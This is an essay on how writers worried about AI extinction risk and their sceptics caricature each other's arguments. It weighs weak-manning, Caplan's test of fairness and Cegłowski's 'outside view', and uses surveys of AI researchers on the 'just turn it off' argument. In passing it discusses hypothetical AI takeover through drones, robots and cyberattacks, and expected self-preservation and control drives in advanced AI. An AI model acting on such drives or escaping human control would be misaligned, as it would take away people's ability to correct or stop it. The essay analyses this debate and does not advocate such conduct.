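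Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, appears in the 2021 survey under "Professional Skeptics", a heading for people whose occupation inclines them to question everything. Yampolskiy quotes him there as saying that doomsday scenarios need "a long sequence of if-then contingencies", and that the failure of any one of them would prevent the disaster. This is an argument about probability, though Yampolskiy uses it to illustrate a type of person. If a scenario has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is about 26%. If each step has a 50% chance, the result is under 2%.

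A worried writer can reasonably answer that the steps may be fewer or more likely than Shermer supposes, or that disaster might arrive by several routes, so blocking one would not be enough. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy discuss the argument in 2023, but they call it incorrect because AI is already harmful. Present harm has no bearing on how likely it is that everyone will die.

A reply to Shermer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists shows how much a quotation helps. The reply says Shermer seems to believe that a superintelligence would need consciousness or emotions to be a threat, then quotes a passage in which he denies that such a machine would be "evil" in any emotional sense. The quotation lets readers see that Shermer was himself attacking the crude version of the worry, in which the machine hates people, and judge whether "seems to believe" is fair.

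Each retelling can distort an argument further. PauseAI writes that sceptics who expect a clever AI to be kind "compare it to friendly domestic animals". The 2023 survey does quote a sceptic on dogs, but that sceptic rejects the comparison, arguing that dogs did not create humans, so how people treat dogs is no guide to how an AI would treat its makers. The sceptic instead compares AI to children, who seldom kill their parents. If PauseAI had this passage in mind, it reversed the argument. The original argument is still weak, because nothing guarantees that a machine will feel about its designers as children do about their parents.

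### What careful sceptics argue

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread as electricity and the internet did. Laboratories may improve their models quickly, but companies need longer to build useful products from them, and organisations need longer still to change how they work, so the large effects would take decades. They expect people to keep control through ordinary means such as monitoring, audits and limits on what a system may do, and they would rather make society resilient to failures than stop powerful AI from spreading.

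The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea of a technological singularity, in which AI systems improve themselves until they are vastly more intelligent than people. He points out that in many fields researchers must work harder and harder to maintain the same rate of progress, and that one slow step, such as manufacturing chips, can hold back everything that depends on it. A forecast of such extreme growth needs strong evidence, and he finds that the idea's best-known philosophical defenders have not supplied it.

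Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that the classic case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines will surpass us is about general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to question one's own goals. The claim that a superintelligent machine could keep any goal, however senseless, is only about skill at finding means to a given end. The two claims therefore do not combine into one argument.

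Some of these arguments prove less than a sceptic might want. If Müller and Cannon are right, they defeat one argument for the danger, but another might succeed. Slow self-improvement could still end in a machine that nobody can control. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, discussing a different sceptic, argue that a machine that thought about its goals might discover moral truths, if there are any, and still have no motive to act on them. Worried writers can give the same reply to Müller and Cannon. They can also ask Narayanan and Kapoor whether competing companies will keep the limits they set. The two sides understand each other in these disputes, none of which depends on the "just unplug it" argument.

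Better arguments sometimes appear beside the poor ones. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* answers the point about arms and legs by describing an AI that takes over with ordinary means, such as drones, robots and cyberattacks. One commenter replied that this concedes the sceptics' case for regulating the uses of AI rather than its intelligence, because if the AI needs robot factories and virus laboratories, people who keep control of those can stop it. The commenter allowed that an AI might be persuasive enough to defeat such control, but said that being intelligent doesn't imply being that persuasive. This argument is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position and stronger than "just unplug it".

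### Has anyone written the sceptics' case down?

Worried writers can reasonably say that they can only answer what somebody has written, and sceptics have left much of their case in interviews and opinion columns. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) support this defence in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They found that the media have sometimes covered criticism of the focus on existential risk extensively, but that there are "hardly any scholarly publications" that develop it rigorously and systematically. They name Müller and Cannon's paper as an exception.

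To fill the gap, they reconstruct the three arguments they consider most popular. The Distraction Argument is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from the harms AI does now. The Argument from Human Frailty is that the danger lies more in people than in machines, and the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument is that people will have several chances to step in. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, so someone from an organisation that opposes the sceptics' case helped to reconstruct it.

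Swoboda and colleagues give the Distraction Argument two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it raises hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they ask to regulate themselves, allows companies to steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. They accept that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry about existential risk. More money could also pay for work on present harms.

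A sceptic could answer that the other three effects would be enough to make the case. But even if the argument were repaired, its conclusion would still be about attention, so a person could accept every step and still think AI is likely to kill everyone. If this is among the most popular sceptical arguments, many readers have never seen a sceptical argument about how large the danger is.

The authors also say that they are "less concerned with exegetic accuracy" and attribute the premises to nobody. This avoids attributing to the people they cite a view they don't hold, but it also means that no one is committed to defending the resulting argument, and a sceptic who dislikes a premise can disown it.

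The gap only partly excuses the lists. It explains why a survey relies so heavily on columns and videos, but the references in Yampolskiy's 2021 survey include scholarly work by sceptics, such as Selmer Bringsjord's 2012 article calling belief in the singularity "logically brittle" and a 2017 preprint by Sebastian Benthall that sets out to refute Bostrom. The survey cites Bringsjord once, in a group with other sources, and gives Benthall a clause about the limits of computation. Yampolskiy's one-sentence reply, that such limits are no obstacle if they lie above human ability, is a good one. These works may fall short of the standard Swoboda and colleagues had in mind, but they set out arguments that readers of the survey learn almost nothing about. Müller and Cannon's paper was also in print before the 2023 survey, and PauseAI's page, which readers still use, doesn't mention that paper, Thorstad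 or *AI as Normal Technology*.

Sceptics bear some responsibility too. People who think a danger is imaginary seldom spend years writing about it, so careful sceptical arguments are few and come late, while people keep repeating the old ones. The remarks traced above date from 2011 to 2019, before ChatGPT, but PauseAI reports what sceptics say in the present tense. Some of the claims, such as that computers can only perform narrow tasks, have aged badly and make today's sceptics look more foolish than they are.

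### The people chosen

Sceptics also object to being grouped with people whose views they don't share. Yampolskiy's list includes an entry called "Let the Smarter Beings Win", and his example is Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who has argued that humanity should make room for superintelligent beings. Yampolskiy says that this "type of skeptic doesn't deny" that such machines would put humanity at great risk. But he defines sceptics as people who doubt the risk, or doubt that safety research is worth the resources. De Garis doubts neither the machines' power nor the danger, and he predicted a global war over whether to build them. His forecast is closer to Yudkowsky's than to Pinker's, but he disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether being replaced would be bad. Counting him as a sceptic can lead readers to think that people who consider extinction unlikely are indifferent to it.

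Yampolskiy does not claim that such people are typical, and says that most AI researchers do not realise they exist. A writer who pools everyone's views, however, can mistake disagreement between sceptics for inconsistency. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy complain that many sceptics think certain features of AI impossible to achieve, except for benevolence, "which is seemingly automatic", and they call this paradoxical. But one of their sources says that nobody can build a superintelligence, and a different one says that a superintelligence would be compassionate. To show that a sceptic is inconsistent, a critic has to find one person who holds both views. Even then, the views may be compatible, since someone can consistently think that superintelligence will never arrive and that it would be harmless if it did.

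Accelerationists are also confused with sceptics. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy distinguish "denialists", who dismiss the dangers and stress the benefits, from "skeptics", who accept some risk and want more research, but then discuss both groups' arguments together. Some accelerationists are also sceptics, and a writer may quote them as such. But Andreessen, the investor whom Mowshowitz quoted on the "Philosopher's Stone", expects AI to transform the world, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will do so quickly. A writer who presents Andreessen as the voice of the sceptics attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor a forecast they reject.

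The same goes for motives. Yampolskiy compares AI companies that play down the danger with tobacco companies that called cigarettes safe, and it is fair to ask whether Nick Clegg had a conflict of interest, since he was an executive at Meta when he expressed his doubts. Swoboda and colleagues cite him alongside Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute who calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", and Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher. Gebru objects that the people warning of catastrophe are the same people who put their money into AI companies.

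## When answering the weak version is fair

PauseAI could defend its list of poor sceptical arguments by saying that its readers hear them all the time and need replies. That defence is reasonable but limited. A critic has a reason to answer a poor argument if many people believe it, a powerful person is acting on it, or the people who hold it are doing harm. Some writers go further and treat who believes an idea as evidence about whether it is true.

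### Arguments that many people hold

The Dish's *The Weak Man Argument* (2009) reprints a passage in which the blogger Julian Sanchez calls weak-manning a pet peeve but allows an exception. He wrote that the weaker argument is sometimes the one most people hold. The best arguments for Christianity may come from Aquinas or Augustine, but he doubted that many people believe because they have read them. He expected this to happen often, because an argument that fits into three sentences is unlikely to be very good but is easier to learn, so it will spread further than a good one.

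A campaigner who talks to the public should expect to hear "just unplug it" more often than Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation of why institutions adopt technology slowly, because the first takes three words and the second takes a long essay. The campaigner therefore has good reason to prepare an answer to the shorter argument.

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a rule for such cases on Econlib (2015), after people accused him of straw-manning his opponents. He thought it fair to criticise a particular person for a foolish view that the person really holds. The harder case is what he called "collective straw manning", when a critic questionably accuses a whole group of a foolish position. If nobody in the group holds the position, the critic has built a straw man. Otherwise, Caplan thinks, the critic is at fault only for overstating how common the position is. By this rule a worried writer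 may say that some sceptics rely on the off switch, but may not say that most do if only a minority do.

Caplan concluded that the way to settle a charge of straw-manning is to compare how common the critic says a view is with how common surveys find it to be, not to judge how silly it sounds. People arguing about AI seldom do this. For example, a commenter under Cal Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* wrote of having met "lots of people" who think that if large language models can't reach superintelligence, nothing can. The argument is bad, since researchers could turn to another method, and the commenter has no doubt met people who make it. But the people one happens to meet are not a fair sample of sceptics, and "lots" could mean anything from some to most.

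Writers can also leave out how many people they mean. "Sceptics claim that AI cannot have goals" sounds like a statement about most sceptics, but the writer, if challenged, can say he meant a few. Commenting on Caplan's post, Eric Rall noticed this gap in the rule. A critic can attack conspicuously bad arguments and ignore better ones, leaving casual observers to think only the bad ones exist, without making a false claim about numbers.

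Another reader objected that even if most adherents hold a foolish argument, refuting it does not refute their view, because people believe stupid things in support of every philosophy. I think most people who accept that smoking causes lung cancer could not describe the studies that established it. Showing that their reasons are bad would reveal something about their education, but it would not make smoking any less dangerous. Similarly, a writer worried about AI who refutes the most popular sceptical argument has shown that many sceptics are mistaken in their reasoning. To show that AI is dangerous, the writer must also answer the best sceptical argument.

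Caplan accepts part of this. He says it is unfair to blame a view's leaders or best adherents for foolish positions that they reject and only the rank and file hold. He thinks this seldom happens to leaders, because they rise by popularity and rarely correct their followers. He thinks it happens much more often to the best adherents, because finding them takes effort and it is convenient to assume that they are hardly better than the rest. Yudkowsky is an exception to the claim about leaders, because he publicly corrected the idea that the danger depends on a machine with a single goal.

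### Arguments from powerful people

A minister who believes that people can always switch an AI off may see no need to require developers to prove it. Anyone who wants to change the minister's mind has to answer that argument, even if there are better ones in the philosophy journals.

Maciej Cegłowski, the web developer whose joke titles Yampolskiy reprinted, gave a reason of this kind for discussing superintelligence at all. In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, published on his website, Idle Words, he said that enough people took the idea seriously "that we have to take them seriously". He named Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and "a whole raft" of Silicon Valley investors and billionaires. The Non Sequitur defended answering bad arguments on similar grounds, after a commenter observed that the people with the largest audiences often make them. If nobody replies, it argued, partly informed readers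 will think the arguments succeed.

In another Econlib post, Caplan described arguing for legalising all drugs on a panel with a Virginia state senator. The senator answered that hard drugs cause serious health and safety problems, that Virginians want them to stay illegal, and that there have to be boundaries somewhere. Caplan thought there were obvious replies, such as that alcohol and tobacco do more harm, and that people could defend any stupid law by saying there have to be boundaries. The senator's arguments would have looked like straw men if Caplan had attributed them to a prohibitionist, but the senator made them himself.

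Caplan was entitled to answer the senator, but his explanation of the senator's performance is more doubtful. He thought the senator knew no decent arguments, because the vast majority of people who favour prohibition know none. But he also wrote that politicians present popular arguments regardless of their merit. If so, the senator may have known better arguments and chosen the ones he thought voters would like. Similarly, a technology executive who tells an interviewer that engineers will simply switch a bad system off may believe it, or may have shortened a longer argument to fit the interview.

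One of Caplan's readers added that an appeal to public opinion is sensible in a democracy, where the will of the people deserves some weight. It is a weak argument for the claim that drugs do more harm when legal, but the senator may have been explaining how an elected official should vote. Critics of officials and executives can easily confuse these two kinds of argument, because officials and executives often talk about what is practical when their critics are asking what is true.

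It can also be fair to ask influential people about views that only their followers hold. Hazel Meade, another reader of Caplan's 2015 post, argued that ordinary supporters won't listen to the other side but will listen to a credible authority on their own side. On this reasoning, a sceptic may fairly press a well-known worried researcher to correct people who say AI is certain to kill everyone, and a worried writer may press a well-known sceptic to correct people who think we could just unplug a dangerous AI. Neither request implies that the leader shares the mistake.

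### Harm done by a fringe

In *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), Alexander, the worried blogger who replied to Pinker, described a conflict between two fair complaints. He imagines that members of the Westboro Baptist Church, a group that pickets funerals, throw bricks through an atheist's window and send him threatening letters. When the atheist asks for help, other religious people tell him to stop talking about Westboro because he is making them all look bad. He answers that he isn't very interested in religion and just wants the bricks to stop.

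Alexander calls these "two equal and opposite problems". Critics should not use a group's fringe to discredit the whole group without ever answering the group's real arguments. But people harmed by the fringe have a right to complain, even though their complaints will unfairly damage the rest of the group. He offers no rule for telling the two situations apart, and critics can use the same words in either one.

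He also gives a reason to doubt that the word "some" is enough to make a criticism fair. He retells an exchange on Tumblr in which a woman he calls Alice said she hated people who frivolously diagnose themselves with autism. Beth, who had diagnosed herself after careful research, took offence, although Alice's words did not cover her. Alexander thinks Beth was right to see a danger, because people picture a category by its typical members. If they often hear about careless self-diagnosers, they will picture one whenever anyone mentions the group, and Beth will have to keep explaining that she is different. On Caplan's scale, Alice did nothing wrong, since she limited her complaint to the people it fitted.

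Caplan's rule applies to one statement at a time, but Alexander worries about the combined effect of many accurate statements, which I don't think any test of a single sentence can detect. But a reader can look at what the person complaining wants. The atheist would be satisfied if Westboro left him alone. If he also asked people to think less of religion in general, the bricks would no longer justify his request. After the April 2026 attack on Altman's home, it was fair to demand that campaign groups expel anyone who talks of violence. A demand that people stop warning about extinction affects many who had no part in the attack, so it needs evidence that the warnings cause violence.

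A reader of Alexander's post suggested that group members who protest "not all of us are like that" should be ready to explain what they are doing about the ones who are. Stop AI, for example, could answer that it had removed its co-founders. The reader added that the question is reasonable only when the fringe is really hurting people, not when it is merely annoying.

### Believers as evidence

The defences so far justify answering a weak argument or complaining about an extreme person. Cegłowski goes further and argues that people should hesitate to believe in a dangerous superintelligence because of the kind of people who already do and what the belief does to them.

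Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years and that humanity must prepare. Taking the "inside view" means examining their arguments, which might seem irrefutable after an hour. Taking the "outside view" means ignoring what they say and looking at the form and context. The visitors wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything in one's experience suggests a cult. He thinks the outside view should sometimes win, because some people can argue well for anything. He says he is very persuadable himself, and used to drive home through the Vermont woods terrified by radio interviews about UFOs. He also cites Alexander, who found in his youth that one crackpot history after another convinced him, though they contradicted each other, and who concluded that he could not trust his own judgement of such things.

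In his outside case against fear of AI, Cegłowski complains that it is "Religion 2.0", with a god that believers build for themselves. He adds that multiplying enormous stakes by tiny probabilities can justify almost anything, and that enthusiasts give credit for outlandish ideas. He also thinks some technology leaders have begun to behave like the power-hungry machine they fear, and names Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator.

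People still share the talk. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommends it, repeats the religious charge, and quotes Cegłowski's joke that AI risk is "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but "completely inaccessible to experiment". The quotation omits the end of his sentence, "given our current technology", which makes a remark about the technology of 2016 look like a permanent objection to the whole subject. Researchers now run experiments on the motives of AI models, including the Anthropic experiments that Amodei used to argue against the pessimists.

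The Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered the talk in 2017 with *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. The response accepts that a cranky appearance is some evidence against an idea, but argues that this evidence loses most of its value once one has heard the arguments, because appearance was only a rough guide to whether they would be good. Many people have wrongly believed they could fly, it notes, and someone who bet against the Wright brothers because of that pattern, instead of looking at their engineering, would have lost.

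He also argues that a good objection should work better against false claims than against true ones. One can derive a contradiction from a clown's claim that 2 + 2 = 5 but not from a clown's claim that 2 + 2 = 4, whereas the objection "You are a clown" works equally well against both. Likewise, someone using the outside view would have dismissed the agronomist Norman Borlaug if he had predicted that he would save a billion lives, since almost nobody in history could credibly say so.

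MIRI's reply is strong for a listener who can judge the arguments, but Cegłowski was talking about one who can't. For that person, an hour of persuasion proves little, and the visitors' robes are some of the best evidence available. MIRI's author might say that such a listener should find somebody competent to ask, and he does offer names. He writes that if people insist on judging by surface appearances, the appearances are good, and he lists researchers such as Stuart Russell, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton.

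Cegłowski mentions Ray Kurzweil, who believes that he will never die, and MIRI's author mentions a Berkeley professor. Each writer chose the example that helped his case. The outside view depends on what the typical believer is like, so a list of odd believers is no better evidence than a list of distinguished ones until somebody shows which is more representative. Nutpicking therefore undermines the outside view in particular, because that view is based entirely on an impression of the believers.

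Several of Cegłowski's outside arguments also concern what the belief does to people. Belief in a coming superintelligence might make programmers arrogant, which would be a good reason to criticise them but would not make superintelligence less likely. MIRI's author compares this reasoning to deciding how much to spend on nuclear security based on one's opinion of the temperament of Leó Szilárd, a physicist who was among the first to see that an atomic bomb was possible.

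Caplan also treats a position's supporters as evidence about it. When few of them know a good argument for it, he writes, that doesn't prove them wrong, but it should make us "very suspicious". He remains suspicious even if a rare supporter produces a good argument, because he thinks intellectuals defend the beliefs they grew up with, as a lawyer defends a client. A reader replied that in his experience clever people often rebel against the views they grew up with, out of anger at having been fooled. Neither offers evidence beyond personal observation.

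### Weak texts in the classroom

Teachers can choose weak opponents without wanting to win an argument. In *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?*, Ribeiro asks whether philosophy professors could be committing the selection form of the straw man fallacy in their ordinary teaching. Aikin and Casey discuss his question in *Don't Feed The Trolls* and report three reasons why such distortions are frequent in class. A text may be historically interesting, easier to teach, or the one that is available.

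A teacher preparing a class on AI risk might assign Cegłowski's talk as the sceptical reading because it is short, free and funny. Students would hear the argument that Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier, but might never hear that research gets harder as a field advances. I don't think the teacher has done anything wrong yet. The students can practise on a simple argument, and the teacher has the rest of the term to bring in Thorstad. The choice would mislead them only if they left the course believing they had read the sceptics' best arguments.

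Aikin and Casey reach a similar conclusion. In one of their examples, two friends are discussing arguments against gay marriage, and one mentions a blogger who feared that gay marriage would allow him to marry his box turtle. They laugh at the argument, and Aikin and Casey see no fallacy because neither friend claims it is the opposition's best. Poor arguments can have many adherents and take up room in a debate, so refuting them can help. In their view, weak-manning becomes a fallacy when someone uses it to end a discussion too early or to make an opponent look incompetent without good grounds.

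### A test of fairness

A reader usually can't see a writer's motives, but can check three things on the page:

- whether the writer names the people who hold the argument, so that others can look them up;
- how common the writer says or implies that the argument is, and on what evidence;
- whether the writer's conclusion is limited to the version that the writer refuted.

Whether answering a weak argument is fair depends mostly on what the writer claims to have shown. Evan Sherman, a reader who commented on Econlib in 2021, pointed out that nobody can cover everything, and that many complaints about a critique amount to wishing its author had written about something else. A writer who refutes one bad argument and claims only that has no duty to discuss the others. But a writer who goes on to claim that the other side has no case does have to discuss them.

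The first half of Cegłowski's talk does fairly well. He names Bostrom, whose book was the leading statement of the worry at the time, and sets out the argument in six premises before attacking it. MIRI's reply praised him for this and complained only of minor errors, such as the suggestion that every intelligent machine would want to improve itself. (Bostrom says only that self-improvement would be useful for many goals.) Cegłowski directs his objections at "Bostrom-style superintelligence", a suitably narrow target. He also tells a story about a joke-telling robot that makes humanity laugh itself to death, which he admits is a "caricature" intended to "vaccinate" his audience. He is honest about this, but the story gives his audience no reason to reject Bostrom's actual argument.

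The second half does worse. Its targets are mostly "AI alarmists" and "AI obsessives", with a few famous names among them. Cegłowski says that anyone persuaded by AI risk has "to adopt an entire basket of deplorable beliefs", which puts the claim at the top of Caplan's scale, above "most". One of these beliefs, he says, is that we probably live in a computer simulation. MIRI's author works on AI risk and calls that hypothesis "deeply questionable", so at least one person accepts the worry without the whole basket. By the end Cegłowski calls the worry "a crazy idea", though most of what he says after he finishes with Bostrom is about the culture of Silicon Valley.

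MIRI's reply passes the test easily. The author answers one named man, Cegłowski, and numbers his 22 arguments and goes through them in order, so anyone can compare the two texts. He makes no claim about how many sceptics agree with Cegłowski. At the end he lists five propositions and says that ceasing to believe any of them would make him much more sympathetic to Cegłowski, so a sceptic who wants to continue the argument knows where to start. Two of the propositions are that a machine can grow in power without growing in benevolence, and that machines can improve themselves in a feedback loop with doubling times closer to weeks than to years.

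Even so, the reply misstates one of the arguments. It reduces the "grandiosity" objection to the claim that massive amounts of value are at stake, and answers that important moments in history do occur. Cegłowski objected that such stakes become an excuse. He recalled communist governments promising a perfect future to explain why nothing worked in the present, and said that his own rich industry was ignoring the poor people around it in California. On distraction, MIRI's reply considers only whether long-term dangers from AI draw attention away from short-term ones, so it leaves the complaint about poverty unanswered. The three questions would not reveal this, because they deal with the choice of target and not the accuracy of the summary, so a reader would have to check the talk itself.

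## Are the chosen arguments and people typical?

Caplan's rule lets a critic attribute a foolish view to as many opponents as surveys show hold it. Two surveys allow a rough check on the caricatures of both camps. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, published the fourth round of its survey of AI researchers in September 2026. Severin Field published a much smaller survey in 2025 that asked researchers about the reasons for their views.

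### How likely researchers think disaster is

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, AI Impacts invited 19,874 of them and received 2,052 replies, or about 10%. It removed people invited by mistake and analysed the rest. The researchers answered in December 2024, more than 18 months before publication.

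Survey respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% from what appears to be the same survey, with some answers as high as 100%.

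Nobody reported how many respondents were nearly certain of disaster, but the other figures set an upper limit. Suppose a share *p* answered 90% and everyone else gave the lowest answer the figures allow, which is 25% for the rest of the top 26%, 10% for the next 25%, and zero for everyone below them. The mean would then be 9% + 0.65*p*. The pooled mean was 18.2%, so at most about 14% of respondents could have answered 90% or more. The real share is probably much lower, because the people in the middle surely didn't all give the lowest possible answer.

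Even at that limit, respondents who were nearly certain would make up 28% of those who gave 10% or more. A sceptic who presents worried researchers as predicting certain death is therefore describing a minority of them. Field names Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, and Yann LeCun, at effectively zero, as examples of how far experts disagree. In the AI Impacts survey, more respondents gave answers close to LeCun's than to Yampolskiy's, with at least a quarter answering 1% or less.

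Most researchers don't fit neatly into one camp. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% thought that machines better than humans at every task would more likely lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Nearly half of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and AI Impacts concluded that "high hopes and dire concerns are usually found together".

The wording of the question seems to matter little. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that each respondent answered two of four versions of a question about outcomes like extinction. In 2023, the median answer was 5% for three of the versions and 10% for the other.

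The low response rate is a bigger problem. A reader of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that unconcerned researchers may never have opened the survey, which had a 15% response rate that year. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, checked for this and found that most groups responded at similar rates. But they could only compare traits they already knew, which don't include the opinions of people who never answered. If the researchers who ignored the fourth survey were half as likely as the respondents to give 10% or more, the true share would be about 28% instead of 51%. The surveys may also understate concern. AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to, and some of the most worried researchers work there.

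Survey results can depend heavily on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among people who chose to attend a public event at Harvard, compared with 16.2% on a similar question among the researchers in 2023. The paper attributes much of the gap to self-selection, though its question also differed slightly and was asked more than two years later.

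Some alarming expert estimates are not about extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. People who quote this result to support fears of extinction misuse it, and so do sceptics who treat those experts as doomsayers.

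Certainty of doom may be more common among the public. Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries for Politico in mid-September 2026. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report on the poll, an average of 12% agreed that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. Between 55% and 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk, so roughly one worried person in five held the extreme view, which makes it neither rare nor typical among worried people.

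### How many sceptics would just turn it off

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked about arguments, whereas AI Impacts asked about probabilities. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and about 10% responded. About two thirds of the final sample of 111 were academics. To choose the objections, Field transcribed 42 interviews with AI experts, extracted the main objections with a language model and rewrote the top nine as statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the survey, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

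| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, academics | Average, industry | Average, safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
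| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

More than a third of these experts accept the off-switch argument, in nearly the same words that writers worried about AI risk mock. PauseAI and Yampolskiy therefore aren't attacking a hollow man, and they have good reason to answer the argument.

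The share of sceptics who believe in the off switch is harder to work out, because Field doesn't report how many people held both opinions. If the sceptics are the 43% who think the risks are overstated, the share could be anywhere from zero to 81% (35 out of 43). If the two opinions were unrelated, it would be 35%, the same as for everyone. Field found that people who held one tended to hold the other, so the share is probably higher than 35%, and it could be a majority.

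People can agree with a statement without relying on it. Someone may agree with the off-switch statement and still think the real reason not to worry is that AGI is far away, an answer that drew slightly more agreement. Field also didn't ask about positions like that of Hawkins, who thought that shutting down a network would be painful, or that of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect control to take audits and monitoring. The words "always" and "just" in the off-switch statement exclude both positions.

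The typical sceptic in the sample isn't dismissive, though. Since 43% called the risks overstated and 77% said researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% of the sample, or nearly half of the sceptics, must have said both. A person can consistently think that others exaggerate a danger and that professionals should still work on it, but a list of bad objections would leave out this opinion.

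A newer and even smaller survey suggests that few researchers fit another caricature, the sceptic who says machines can never match people. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in early October 2026. According to Playtech's Romanian report, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, only 3.9% thought AGI impossible, while 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Most saw the main dangers in how people might use AI and in its effects on society, which is close to what Swoboda and colleagues call the Argument from Human Frailty. Yet 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

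None of these surveys covers the columnists, executives and politicians whom writers on both sides often quote. Field didn't ask respondents for a probability of extinction, so we can't tell whether people who put the risk near zero rely on the off-switch argument more than those who put it at 5%.

### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Writers worried about AI risk often suspect that sceptics haven't read the case for concern, and Field's results partly support them. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to preserve itself and gain power. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. More respondents, 47%, said they knew the broader alignment problem at least fairly well.

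People who knew the terms were less sceptical. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

The evidence for this is thin. Only 23% of the sample, or about 25 people, were familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15% is about four people. Some of the 25 were presumably safety researchers, who know the terms from their work and nearly all reject the off switch. Across the whole sample, the correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. People may also read about safety because they are already worried, rather than become worried by reading about it.

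People can know an argument without knowing its name. Although 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is most of what the term means. Field's abstract makes the respondents seem more ignorant than they were, because it says that only 21% "had heard of" the idea, when 21% was the share who knew it at least fairly well. A worried writer who quoted the abstract accurately would still mislead readers.

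The survey also shows how some experts picture the worried camp. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent named the belief that AGI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Another complained that people wrongly assume the warnings are only about language models. At least one expert attributes the film version to the worried camp, but Field published only a selection of answers, so we can't tell how many others do.

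### Why people meet the untypical ones

Political scientists have measured how badly people misjudge the other side in ordinary politics. In *The Parties in Our Heads* (2018), Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood asked Americans what share of each party's supporters belonged to groups people associate with it. Respondents thought 32% of Democrats were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, when about 6% were. They thought 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when about 2% did. In an experiment, partisans who learned the real figures saw the other party's supporters as less extreme.

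Ahler and Sood studied what kind of people belong to each party. *The Perception Gap* (2019), by More in Common, an organisation that studies political division, compared party members' opinions with what the other party thought they were. It surveyed about 2,100 American adults just after the 2018 midterm elections. Democrats and Republicans estimated that 55% of their opponents held extreme views, but only about 30% did. The gap was almost three times as large among people who read the news most of the time as among those who read it only now and then. This is a correlation, and strong partisans may both read more news and think worse of their opponents.

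Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Jay Van Bavel offer part of an explanation in *Inside the Funhouse Mirror Factory* (2024), a review of research on social media. They cite a finding that about 3% of active accounts are toxic but produce a third of all content. On these figures, the average toxic account posts about 16 times as much as the average other account. Someone who treats the posts they see as a sample of people will greatly overestimate how many people are hostile.

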